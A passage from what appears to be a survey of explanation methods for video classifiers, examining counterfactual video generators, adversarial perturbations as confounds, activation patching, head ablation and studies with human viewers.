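| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 7.86 | 47.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 11.8 | 57.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 10.5 | 44.7 |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 8.61 | 32.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 6.45 | 19.8 |

Varshney and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.10, at which the flip rate drops to 0.79. This suggests that about a fifth of the original flips depended on differences so faint that the clean-up removed them. That would be a serious problem for an explanation, since a viewer would hardly see these differences.

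The clean-up may also damage the video, because combining original pixels with softer, decoded ones can leave seams. The FID is worse at every threshold than with no clean-up, and the FVD is worse at all but the highest, which is hard to explain if the clean-up only removes noise. Some flips may therefore have failed because of the seams. Running the target model on a video that combines the original and the unguided reference along the same mask would show how much the seams matter.

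In the published examples, the clean-up makes the changes easier to read. In one clip, it concentrates the differences on the face, whereas before they spread to a microphone in the picture. The counterfactuals for anger have furrowed brows and tight lips, and those for sadness have lowered corners of the mouth and redness around the eyes. The 79% of flips that remain after the clean-up are better candidates for explanations than the full set.

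### Actions that never happen

Counterfactual videos of faces and hearts need fairly small changes within a fixed layout. Something-Something V2 is harder because the target action may require an event missing from the original clip. Varshney and colleagues report only selected examples for this dataset, without a flip rate. Their target model was VideoMAE.

In one pair of examples, "bending something so that it deforms" was meant to become "bending something until it breaks". In one clip, a visible break appeared in the middle of a straw, while in the other the fold only brightened and deformed somewhat. In another pair, "pouring something into something" was meant to become pouring until it overflows. The container looked fuller, but no liquid spilled.

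Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the model often assigned the target class with high confidence even though the video did not show the action, and suggest that it may rely on biases in the dataset or on the background. If so, these videos would be useful explanations, because they would reveal that the classifier can predict overflowing when nothing overflows. But the same videos could result from adversarial changes that exploit the classifier without revealing anything it normally uses, and we cannot tell from the examples which is the case.

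Starting from a partly noised clip may also limit LD-ViCE. *Back to the Feature* argues that a diffusion model started this way can change textures but not large movements, which it determines at higher noise levels. If so, LD-ViCE would be least able to change motion in the clips whose labels depend on it most.

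## Tests of whether an explanation identifies a cause

When LD-ViCE generates a video in which no liquid spills but a classifier predicts that a container overflows, something in the new video must have changed the prediction. The video alone doesn't show what that was, or what makes containers overflow. Papers on video models use "causal" for claims as different as these, and each claim needs its own kind of test.

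### Three causal claims

Take the earlier example of an ultrasound model whose grainy training scans came mostly from patients with weak hearts. Someone studying the model might make any of these claims:

- Adding grain to a scan lowers the model's estimate. This is an *input effect*.
- A particular filter or attention head inside the model lowers the estimate when it responds to grain. This is an *internal effect*.
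- Grain weakens the heart. This would be a *real-world cause*.

Both claims about the model could be true, even though grain doesn't affect the heart. The table shows what each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Input effect | Internal effect | Real-world cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | For very small changes to the clip | For very small changes to an activation | No |
| Removal test | Yes, compared with the chosen filler | Only if the test replaces an activation | No |
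| Counterfactual video | Yes, for all the changes taken together | No | No |

A gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but removing an object is a large one. If a ball appears in ten frames but the model's score stops rising once it appears in three, the gradient is zero in every frame, even though removing the ball from all ten would overturn the prediction. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a paper on language models, notes that gradients can approximate causal effects unreliably. Gradients are popular because one backward pass covers every component, whereas an intervention needs a separate run for each.

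Establishing a real-world cause requires an experiment on the world or assumptions about how the world works. Running the model alone cannot establish one, however many times it is run.

### MERIT's frame profile

In *Lost in Adaptation*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that turning a language model into a video-language model, which answers written questions about videos, can weaken its reasoning about the order of events. Their remedy, MERIT, mixes the adapted model's attention weights with those of the original language model, searching for the best mixture layer by layer. MERIT improved temporal reasoning in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models and five benchmarks.

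To see which frames a model relied on, they take the margin $s$ between the answer it chose and the best alternative. Each frame $\tau$ enters the language model as a set of visual tokens, which together hold $m$ numbers $v_{\tau,1},\dots,v_{\tau,m}$. To score the frame, they multiply each number by its gradient and add up the sizes of the results:

$$\mathrm{score}(\tau)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big|v_{\tau,i}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial v_{\tau,i}}\Big|$$

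The main example is a question about how a victim died. The original model's scores concentrate on a phone call, and it wrongly answers that delayed help caused the death. The repaired model answers correctly, with high scores where someone restrains the victim and where the victim later lies motionless. The caption calls this a shift to "distributed causal evidence", which fits the plot, since the restraint helps to explain the death. But the abstract also reports that the model relies more on such evidence. That is a claim about how the input affects the model's answer, and these scores are not enough to establish it.

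The absolute value hides whether a frame supports the answer or counts against it. It also prevents contributions from cancelling. If two numbers in a frame contribute +2 and −2 to the margin of a linear model, the frame scores 4, although setting both to zero would leave the margin unchanged. Fu and colleagues then rescale each profile to run from 0 to 1, so the top frame always scores 1 and the profiles cannot show which model depends more on a given frame.

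The calculation also has a problem with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because it holds that reasoning fixed. If a frame led the model to write that someone had tied the victim up, and the answer followed from those words, the profile could miss much of the frame's influence.

A better test would replace the two key events with nearby frames, have the model rewrite its reasoning, and measure the change in its margin. It would repeat this with the phone call and with an equal number of randomly chosen frames, in both models and on many questions chosen in advance. The results would support the claim if replacing the two events lowered the repaired model's margin more than replacing random frames did, and more than replacing the same events lowered the original model's margin.

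MERIT has better evidence for an internal effect. Fu and colleagues scaled down the attention outputs of the layers their search had selected in the unmodified models. In LongVA-7B, scaling these outputs to 40% reduced the reasoning score by 35.1% and the average of the other scores by 2.7%. The contrast was weaker for InternVL3-8B, the model in the phone-call example. Switching off the selected layers reduced its score by 58.2% on reasoning and 35.2% on the rest. These tests compare kinds of question. Scaling down an equal number of other layers would show whether the effect is specific to the selected ones.

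### Edits that respect causes in the world

Spyrou, Vlontzos and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation*, deal with causes in the real world and do not try to explain a classifier. They start from an assumed causal graph of age, gender, beards and baldness. Under this graph, an edit that turns a bearded man into a woman should also remove the beard.

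A language model writes prompts that follow the graph, and an existing video editor carries them out. A vision-language model then evaluates a frame of the result, and the system uses that feedback to rewrite the prompt. On 67 face videos with the editor TokenFlow, this raised the success rate for age changes from 67% to 94%. Another vision-language model judged success by answering multiple-choice questions about the edited frames.

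Edits like these can be worse for explaining a classifier because they respect the graph. Suppose a classifier changes its label when an edit turns the bearded man into a woman. The edit removes the beard and also changes the rest of the face, so either change could be responsible. A video of the same woman with a beard would separate the two, because it would differ from the video without one only in the beard.

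Spyrou and colleagues can also produce such videos. An extra instruction to ignore gender when editing a beard raised the success rate for beards with TokenFlow from 43% to 76%. Running a classifier on videos of men and women with and without beards would show the effect of each attribute and whether the two interact. The graph would help design that test, but the evidence would come from the classifier's responses.

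### Flips from changes nobody can see

A flipped prediction shows only that the model's output crossed a decision boundary, so a drop in confidence from 51% to 49% counts as much as a drop from 99% to 1%. The larger problem is that the change that caused the flip may be invisible.

A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has $n=2{,}408{,}448$ input values. Consider a linear model with weights $w_i$, and let an attacker change each value by at most $\varepsilon$:

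$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i,\qquad \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big]=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

The attacker gets the maximum by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and that $\varepsilon=1/255$, a single step of brightness on an ordinary screen. The score can then move by

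$$2{,}408{,}448\times 0.001\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 9.4$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this invisible change is enough to take the model from 99% confidence in a class to below 1%. It moves the score about as much as an obvious change does. Changing a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by half the full brightness range, in all 16 frames and in the most effective direction, moves the score by 9.6.

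Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each value goes up or down by one step at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of $0.001\sqrt{n}/255\approx0.006$. A model can therefore be very steady under random noise and still change its answer under an attack of the same strength.

An adversarial attack can work on a nonlinear video network if the network is roughly linear over each tiny step, because the attack can recompute the gradient after every step. So whenever an explanation method flips a model's prediction by following its gradient, an adversarial change could explain the flip, rather than the cause the method claims to have found.

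An explanation can look realistic without showing what the classifier responded to. *FiRe* (2026) describes ACE, an earlier method for photographs that starts with an adversarial search and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful. The classifier may have responded to a pattern that nobody could interpret, while the diffusion model added the recognisable object in the final picture.

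### How BTTF searches for a counterfactual

The BTTF method in *Back to the Feature* searches through videos that could have followed from the same first frame. It uses Wan-I2V, a diffusion model that generates a video from a still image. Once the image and settings are fixed, the output depends only on the starting noise, $z_T$, which BTTF adjusts until the video gets the target label.

The search has two stages. The inversion stage looks for noise that roughly reproduces the original video. The generator turns $z_T$ into a clean latent $\hat z_0$ in a single denoising step, and the search brings it closer to the original video's latent $z_i$:

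$$\mathcal L_I=\lVert\hat z_0-z_i\rVert_1$$

The second stage starts from that noise and brings in the classifier. It decodes $\hat z_0$ into a video $\hat x$, runs the classifier on it, and minimises

$$\mathcal L_C=-\log p_{\text{target}}(\hat x)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{9N_f}\sum_{n=1}^{N_f}\big\lVert G(\hat x_n)-G(x_n)\big\rVert_F^2$$

The first term rewards confidence in the target label. The second compares each of the $N_f$ frames with the original using a Gram matrix $G$, a 3-by-3 table of how the colour channels vary together. The table does not record position, so a shape can move without penalty if the overall colours stay the same.

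Wan-I2V also takes a text prompt. With a prompt such as "a person kicking", the generator could produce a kick from what it learned in training, regardless of what the classifier responds to. BTTF therefore uses the same sentence, such as "This is a synthetic video", for all classes when fine-tuning the generator and during the search. The target label influences the generator only through the classifier's gradient, whereas LD-ViCE's standard prompt names the target.

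The inversion stage matters less than the two-stage description suggests. According to the supplement to *Back to the Feature*, it runs for 40 updates on videos of emotional faces but none on Shape-Moving. For human actions, the researchers choose between 0 and 40 by hand, using fewer updates when the original and target actions differ more. How close the result stays to the original therefore depends partly on their judgement of how different the two actions are.

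Fixing the first frame also limits what BTTF can find. Vasu and colleagues suspected that a classifier recognised washing from the sink. The sink is already in the first frame, which the generator has to continue, so BTTF would have great difficulty removing it and might change the person's movement instead. BTTF therefore favours explanations based on motion.

### Shape-Moving

Shape-Moving, the synthetic dataset of drifting shapes, has 64,000 videos of 65 frames each. The label is the direction of movement, which no single frame shows, so a convincing counterfactual has to change the movement. In the published examples, the counterfactuals for a "down" video show the object moving left, up or right, as requested.

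*Back to the Feature* also tests three versions of classifier guidance, the kind of gradient steering that LD-ViCE uses. One edits each frame separately, one starts from a half-noised video, and one starts from pure noise. LPIPS compares frames using the features of an image network, and a lower score means the frames are more alike.

| Method on Shape-Moving | Flip rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | FVD |
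|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, frame by frame | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 160 | 2,072 |
| Guidance from half noise | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 145 | 1,796 |
| Guidance from full noise | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 68 | 682 |
| BTTF | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 27 | 250 |

Editing frames separately rarely works, as expected when no single frame contains the label. The version that starts from half noise flips every prediction and matches BTTF on SSIM, but its FVD is seven times as high. It may change the label without producing the requested movement, which would support the objection that starting from partial noise preserves too much of the original motion.

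FVD can't confirm that the object moved in the target direction, because it only measures how unusual the videos are. This is easy to check directly on Shape-Moving, where a simple tracker could follow the object and count how often it moves in the target direction. The published results show examples of this movement but don't report a count. With a count, readers could separate flips that come from new motion from those that come from something else.

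### A plain attack with better scores

*Back to the Feature* compares BTTF with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial attack. PGD repeatedly shifts the pixels to make the target label more likely, and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds a set limit. The target model, E-swin, classifies face videos from the MEAD dataset into eight emotions.

| Measure on MEAD | BTTF | PGD attack |
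|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (higher is better) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| FID (lower is closer) | 19.03 | 0.68 |
| FVD (lower is closer) | 275.44 | 0.53 |

The attack scores best on every measure, but it does not explain the model's prediction. Its changes look like noise, while BTTF's videos show recognisable changes of expression. An altered video scores well if it changes the label and stays close to the original, and an invisible perturbation does both almost perfectly.

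E-swin is easy to attack. Its accuracy falls from 98.9% on ordinary clips to 0% under a ten-step attack. The attack limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 20. If input values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 12.6 million of them, each value changes by at most about 1.4 levels on a 0–255 brightness scale.

BTTF follows the gradient of the same fragile model, so the label changes it produces on MEAD are open to the same doubt. A video might both show a sadder face and contain a faint pattern that was enough to produce the label "sad". One could save the intermediate videos and check whether the label changes before the face does. One could also compress or slightly blur the finished video and check whether the new label survives, although a surviving label could still come from a more robust adversarial pattern.

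For human actions, the researchers used A-swinR, a more robust model that they trained on attacked clips from NTU RGB+D, a dataset with 60 action classes. A-swinR correctly classifies 54.2% of ordinary clips and 35.8% of attacked ones, so a small perturbation is less likely to explain a change in its prediction. But its low accuracy makes it a poor stand-in for the models people would want to deploy. Even with A-swinR, PGD scored better than BTTF on SSIM and LPIPS while producing meaningless noise.

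### The "kicking" videos

BTTF's most useful result came from A-swinR. When the target was "kicking", the generated videos consistently showed a person stepping backwards, and nobody kicked. BTTF then examines the training data, where many "kicking" videos show one person kicking while another moves back to dodge. It concludes that the classifier had learned to treat the retreat as a kick.

This is better evidence than a flip rate because the counterfactuals suggested a specific mistake that a viewer can see, and the training videos offer a reason the classifier would make it. A heat map over the dodging person could not have shown that moving backwards was the important part.

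The retreat could also come from the generator's fine-tuning, which used the NTU training set too and so included the same people dodging the same kicks. Stepping back may be the easiest movement for the generator to produce from a picture of someone standing alone.

The generator can also add movements that the target label doesn't need. When the researchers turned a salute into cheering without the inversion stage, the person stepped to the right before raising both arms. The classifier was 98% confident in "cheer" with or without the extra step. A "kicking" search may also have used little or no inversion, since the advice is to reduce it when the actions are very different. But an accidental step would probably not go backwards every time, so the classifier's gradient is still the more likely cause.

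Researchers could settle the question with little effort by using real footage. They could collect clips in which a person steps back and nobody kicks, along with clips of people stepping forwards or sideways, and count how often A-swinR labels each kind "kicking". This test needs no generator and would also show how common the mistake is, which the selected examples do not.

BTTF is too slow to provide that kind of count. Generating one counterfactual for a four-second video takes about two hours on an 80 GB A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The published algorithm makes 100 updates at each number of denoising steps from 1 to 15, or 12,000 passes through the denoiser in total, and it also has to compute gradients back through those passes. Ten counterfactuals for each of the 60 NTU classes would take one processor 50 days. BTTF is better suited to suggesting a few mistakes for researchers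 to test in other ways.

### When the generator creates the effect

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, warn that a generator trained to make altered versions differ "can manufacture the very contrast it is asked to measure". They study systems that flag crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. These systems usually take features from another network as input, so their method alters those features rather than the pixels. It represents each video as a graph of who is present, what they do and what happens as a result, then regenerates the features with part of the graph removed.

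The generator was trained only to reconstruct the original features, never to produce a difference. A control removed the same number of random items from the graph. Removing the outcomes and the events that led to them changed the scores of all six detectors far more than the random removals did, even though both kinds of removal changed the features by about the same amount.

The control is a good one, but some of the difference between targeted and random removals could still come from the audit's own encoder. This separate network, which encodes the graph, had a training term that pushed its output away from the original when the outcomes were missing. Without this term, the difference disappeared. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev therefore describe their result as dependence on content that the graph controls, not as the effect of removing a concept.

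BTTF could use a similar control. Searches for other labels, with the same first frames and amount of inversion, would show how often people in the generated videos step back when the target is not "kicking". A search guided by a classifier with random weights would show which movements the generator tends to add by itself.

### Planted cues

The most direct way to test an explanation is to train a model on a chosen cue and check whether the explanation identifies it. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) planted a shortcut at the first point of a sequence in one class. The average gradient for that class, which had been spread fairly evenly, became concentrated around the planted point. The gradient method succeeded here, but the case was easy because the cue was at one fixed position.

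A saliency map can highlight a cue but misrepresent how much the model depends on it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added a watermark to different shares of the training images in a task with zebras and horses. As the share rose above 25%, the watermark's effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%, at which point the model used nothing else. Over the same range, the watermark's average rank among 12 image segments moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. The map revealed the watermark early, but the small change in rank would have given little warning of how much the model came to depend on it.

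The closest test to video comes from Wang (2026), in *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, which uses sequences of 3D points from a depth camera. The method divides the body into regions and asks whether the model needs a region's motion or its shape. It runs the model on four versions of the clip: the original, one with the region frozen in place, one with a single moving point instead of the region, and one with a single still point. Writing $\varphi$ for the class score of each version,

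$$S_{\text{motion}}=\tfrac12\big[(\varphi_{\text{original}}-\varphi_{\text{frozen}})+(\varphi_{\text{moving point}}-\varphi_{\text{still point}})\big]$$

$$S_{\text{shape}}=\tfrac12\big[(\varphi_{\text{original}}-\varphi_{\text{moving point}})+(\varphi_{\text{frozen}}-\varphi_{\text{still point}})\big]$$

These are Shapley values with two players, the region's motion and its shape. They add up to the total loss from replacing the region with a still point.

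To test the method, Wang made two tasks from the same kind of clips. In the motion task, one class has the right arm moving at a quarter of its normal speed. In the shape task, one class has an arm three times as thick. Wang trained a separate model for each task and measured how much of the arm's importance the method attributed to motion.

| Model | Motion share, motion task | Motion share, shape task |
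|---|---|---|
| P4Transformer | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| PSTNet | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Mamba4D | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The share is higher in the motion task for all three models, so the explanation follows the planted cue. In a simpler synthetic test, the shares were 1.00 and 0.00. A method that only marked the arm would have looked equally good in both tasks.

The shares of 0.60 and 0.61 are harder to interpret because the method attributes most of the arm's importance to motion, even though only the arm's thickness distinguishes the classes in the shape task. Wang suggests that freezing the arm also changes its pose in each frame, which could affect a model that uses only shape. Alternatively, the models may respond to motion even though it doesn't help them. Planting a cue guarantees that it is useful for the task, but the model may still use other cues.

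It doesn't even guarantee that the model learns the cue. In six training runs of P4Transformer on both tasks, the motion model beat chance in only three. In all three of those runs, the arm's motion share was higher in the motion task, and in two it was clearly higher.

Wang also altered the region with the highest motion score in each of 40 ordinary action clips. Freezing the region changed the prediction in 42% of clips, while playing its movement backwards did so in 22%. The model's predictions seem to have depended more on whether the region moved than on which way it moved.

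There seems to be no published test of this kind on ordinary video. The test is easier with points, because software can freeze an arm without inventing what was behind it. With ordinary footage, a generator would have to fill in the background, which brings back the problem of what the generator adds. Researchers could avoid this by filming the cue or using computer graphics.

### Interventions inside the model

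Testing an internal effect requires changing something inside the network. A common method is activation patching. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the usual steps. Researchers choose two inputs that differ in one key fact and lead to different answers, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one. They run the model on the clean input and save the activation of one component. Then they run it on the corrupted input with the saved activation in place, and see how far the answer moves back. With $\mathrm{LD}$ for the clean answer's score minus the corrupted answer's score, the recovery is usually

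$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the component alone restores the answer.

Changing an activation and observing the effect on the output gives stronger evidence of a cause than a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. A probe may find information that the model never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) makes this distinction with image transformers that count objects. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activation at one object's position in a two-object image with the activation from an image that contained only that object. The model's answer changed from 2 to 1, although the object at that position was the same in both images. The original activation evidently contained information about the rest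 of the picture. A heat map drawn from a middle layer can therefore mislead viewers who assume that the activation at each position describes only what is there.

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, applied patching to ViViT, a video transformer, using two bowling clips. The ball hits the pins in one and rolls into the gutter in the other, but the model labels both "bowling". A probe distinguished the clips with 100% accuracy from the first layer, which Chereddy dismisses as a response to superficial differences.

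Chereddy also removed the 10% of tokens that contributed most to "bowling". The class score for the strike fell only from 17.00 to 16.66, so the highlighted ball and pins were not necessary for the label.

The patching results are less informative than they look. Chereddy copied single components from the strike run into the gutter run and reports that attention blocks recovered 38% to 54% of the difference between the runs, and MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately) 42% to 60%. But the formula compares the size of the change caused by patching with the size of the difference between the runs, and checks only that the two point in broadly the same direction. A large change almost at right angles to the real difference would therefore count as a large recovery. The 14 published percentages also add up to 672%, so they cannot be shares of one signal.

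The experiment also measured the effect on a later activation rather than on the output, which was "bowling" in both cases. It shows that some parts of the model influence others, but not that any of them influences the prediction. Chereddy acknowledges that, with only one pair of clips, the differences may reflect the background rather than the outcome of the throw.

A much larger study in November 2026 shows why testing components one at a time can mislead. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, examined four video transformers, each with 384 attention heads. They switched off a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times, replacing each head's output with its average. If $S_n$ is the set of heads missing in trial $n$ and $D(S_n)$ the resulting loss of accuracy, the importance of head $h$ is its average loss over the $N_h$ trials that included it:

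$$I(h)=\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n:\,h\in S_n}D(S_n)$$

For V-JEPA, removing the top quarter of heads in this ranking reduced accuracy on ten Something-Something V2 actions by 34.3 percentage points, while removing the bottom quarter raised it by 3.9 points. The ranking also carried over to other tasks. Removing the same top quarter reduced accuracy by 31.1 points when the task was to tell leftward from rightward motion.

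Yang and colleagues also ranked the heads by how far their attention reaches across the picture. Removing the quarter with the shortest reach caused a drop of 43.6 points, more than removing the top-scoring quarter did. Many of these short-range heads had modest individual scores, but together they pass information across the picture through successive layers. Scores for single frames can likewise miss what a group of interchangeable frames contributes.

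Yang and colleagues then gave these short-range heads a fixed attention pattern, the same for every video, which recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Much of what the heads do is therefore routine mixing of neighbouring patches, so a map of where they attend in a particular clip would reveal little about that clip.

These experiments show that the heads matter for the information in V-JEPA's features, but they don't directly show how much the heads matter for the decisions of a classifier that has already been trained. V-JEPA doesn't label actions by itself, so Yang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on its features after every removal, and each new classifier could learn to use the remaining heads. A classifier trained beforehand could not adapt, so it might lose more accuracy, and different heads might matter most.

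## Studies with viewers and in medicine

An explanation can pass every test on the model and still be useless to the person reading it. In most studies of video explanations with viewers, people rated explanations or chose between them rather than using them to do a task. Their answers show what people find readable and convincing, but are much weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful or that it would help a doctor notice a model's mistake.

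### REVEX and its expert viewers

Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, adapted six existing methods to video. All six black out parts of a clip and record the target model's confidence in the correct class:

- LIME divides the clip into about 200 irregular regions and hides roughly half of them at random, 1,000 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the confidence from which regions are visible, and uses the coefficients as scores.
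- Kernel SHAP also makes 1,000 runs on irregular regions, but varies how many it hides and weights the runs so that the scores approximate Shapley values.
- RISE hides random cells of a coarse grid with four steps in time and seven by seven cells in space, again 1,000 times.
- LOCO hides one region at a time and records the change in confidence.
- The univariate method hides everything except one region.
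- Occlusion sensitivity moves a block through the picture and through time.

RISE scores each position by the model's average confidence when that position is visible. If $M_k$ is the $k$-th mask, $V$ the video and $f$ the confidence, the score of position $p$ is

$$S(p)=\frac{\sum_k M_k(p)\,f(M_k\odot V)}{\sum_k M_k(p)}$$

RISE enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the clip by smooth interpolation, so the masks and their average have soft edges. A RISE map therefore looks smooth whatever the model does.

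Gaya-Morey and colleagues explained the predictions of three networks on 30 clips from Kinetics-400 and 30 from ETRI-Activity3D, which shows people doing everyday tasks at home. They used only clips that all three networks classified correctly. Applying every method to every prediction gave 1,080 explanations. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE did best on deletion and insertion AUC, with LIME slightly ahead on insertion. Three experts also rated the explanations from −2 to +2. RISE averaged 1.56, about a point more than LIME in second place, and the univariate method came last at −0.68.

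A later version of *REVEX* leaves out the ratings and adds UCF101 and more automated tests. In that version, LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores, while RISE did best on average drop, another measure of lost confidence. Accuracy in the pointing game reached only 53%.

*Exploración de las preferencias de usuarios expertos sobre las regiones de importancia* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from six AI experts, who each spent three to four hours on 1,080 explanations made in the same way. The table compares their ratings with results from the 2024 study's removal test, which involved searching for the smallest set of pixels whose removal lowers the model's confidence by a given amount.

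| Method | Place in the removal test | Mean rating from six experts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.54 |
| RISE | 2 | 1.39 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3 | 0.36 |
| LOCO | 4 | −0.09 |
| Occlusion sensitivity | 5 | 0.37 |
| Univariate | 6 | −0.81 |

The method that the experts rated worst also did worst in the removal test, but the experts rated RISE far above LIME, a gap that the test did not show. They also preferred occlusion sensitivity to LOCO, although LOCO did better in the test. Only RISE and occlusion sensitivity use a regular grid instead of irregular regions. The 2024 study suggests that its viewers liked RISE because its maps are smooth, without hard edges, and notes that this smoothness did not improve its scores in the automated tests. Both studies raise the question of whether blurring the other methods' maps would improve their ratings. If blurring improved the ratings but not the removal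 scores, the ratings would largely reflect how the maps look.

The statistics in the 2025 study make the result look more certain than it is. The analysis appears to treat all 6,480 ratings as independent, although they came from six people and 60 clips. RISE's lead is probably large enough to survive a stricter analysis, at least for AI experts, but it is less clear that the smaller differences would.

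The display may matter too. The researchers showed only the top 30% of regions, dropped negative scores and stretched the colours to the full range, so weak evidence could look as bright as strong evidence. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how the characteristics and design of maps for photographs affect people's judgement of whether a map captures an object.

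### Why a high rating does not establish faithfulness

The six experts judged whether the highlighted regions seemed reasonable. They saw the clip, its label and the map, but not how the model reached its answer. So they would give a map that highlighted a tennis player the same rating whether the model had relied on the player or on the court.

As in the pointing game, a map that faithfully highlights the court could lower a method's score. Gaya-Morey and colleagues interpret their scores more modestly, as a measure of how well the regions a method highlights match those the viewer considers important.

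Studies with viewers can reveal more if the task has a right answer, such as predicting what the model will do with a new clip. The 2025 study cites an experiment on still images by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which saliency maps gave people limited help in making such predictions. It also cites a more encouraging result from Selvaraju and colleagues, who found that untrained people could use Grad-CAM to tell a stronger image network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions.

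Neither *REVEX* nor its follow-up could test whether an explanation helps people notice errors, because both excluded every clip that a network got wrong.

### Video-TCAV and the moving racket

Concept methods are meant to spare viewers from guessing what a bright patch means. In their tennis experiment, Saha and colleagues used Video-TCAV, their video version of Kim and colleagues' concept method for images.

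They used an object detector to find players, rackets and balls in tennis clips from Kinetics-400, and checked the results by hand. They collected 25 to 30 examples per concept, either moving clips or repeated stills. For each concept $C$, a linear classifier that separates it from the others in the comparison supplies the direction in the model's activations. The score is the share of 30 tennis clips, $X$, for which a small step in that direction raises the score for "playing tennis":

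$$\mathrm{TCAV}_C=\frac{|\{x\in X:\;S_C(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

Here $S_C(x)$ is the sensitivity of the class score to the concept for clip $x$. As a control, Saha and colleagues included a "concept" made from random clips. In the last of the three layers they examined, the random concept still had some importance when they tested static concepts, but negligible importance when they tested moving ones. The model therefore seems to use the moving examples in a way that it doesn't use arbitrary clips.

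The way the clips were made weakens the comparison between moving and static concepts. Each moving crop follows its object, so a racket stays near the middle while the background shifts. Padding fills the space around the object in frames where it looks smaller. Moving examples can therefore have a border that changes from frame to frame, unlike static examples, which repeat a single frame. The linear classifier might have learned to detect this changing border as well as the movement. Adding the same border to the static examples would test this.

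The score also does not measure strength, because a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. Saha and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can artificially raise or lower a concept's importance. They did not test whether viewers understood the results better than they would a heat map.

### DANCE: a classifier built from concepts

Video-TCAV tests concepts on a finished model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, instead build the concepts into the classifier, in a method called DANCE. A pretrained video network turns the clip into a feature vector $x$. A new layer turns $x$ into concept activations $z$, and a new classifier uses only those activations to choose an action:

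$$z=W_C\,x,\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(W_A\,z),\qquad \mathrm{contribution}_{m,c}=z_m\,W_A[c,m]$$

The last expression is the contribution of concept $m$ to class $c$. If the concept "lifting" has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for "bench press", it adds 1.8 to that class's score.

DANCE separates motion, object and scene concepts. For motion, it tracks people's joints through short clips from the training videos and groups similar sequences. Each group becomes a concept, which viewers see as a moving stick figure. For objects and scenes, the language model GPT-4o lists things and places that usually go with each action. A second model then estimates how well each phrase fits each training video, and these estimates serve as labels for training the concept layer.

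DANCE leaves the pretrained network unchanged but trains the concept layer and the final classifier, so it explains a new model rather than one already in use, for example in a hospital. The new model was less accurate than an ordinary classifier on UCF101 (by 0.9 points) and on HAA-100, another action dataset (by 2.8 points), but slightly more accurate on KTH and Penn Action. Even when their accuracy is similar, the old and new models may rely on different evidence.

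The contributions describe the final step exactly, which a heat map is not guaranteed to do. The concept names are less reliable, because GPT-4o generates "bench" from the class name "bench press", and the concept layer may learn to respond to anything that usually accompanies bench pressing, such as the look of a gym. Hiding the bench and checking whether the activation falls would reveal this.

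When Lee and colleagues reversed a clip of someone bowing, the prediction changed to "burpee" and a concept resembling standing up appeared in the explanation. This is encouraging, but it is a single example. They also took a model trained on UCF101 and tested it on videos with altered backgrounds. The explanation showed that the model gave no weight to a relevant movement when predicting "volleyball spiking". Setting that weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one new one. This is evidence that the explanation was actionable, although the people who acted on it had designed the method.

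In the first part of the DANCE user study, viewers compared DANCE with three alternatives and chose the explanation that better helped them understand the prediction. More than 70% of responses favoured DANCE in each comparison. In the second part, viewers saw a concept beside the clips that activated it most and rated how well they matched from 1 to 5. DANCE's motion concepts averaged 4.3, compared with 3.4 for concepts defined by experts and 2.3 for phrases from GPT-4o.

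### What stick figures leave out

A year later, DANCE's concepts scored much lower in a similar test in *TraCE*, which shares three authors with DANCE. *TraCE* argues that joint positions cannot represent a moving object or an interaction between people. For example, a stick figure cannot depict a video in which two objects slide towards each other and only a hand is visible.

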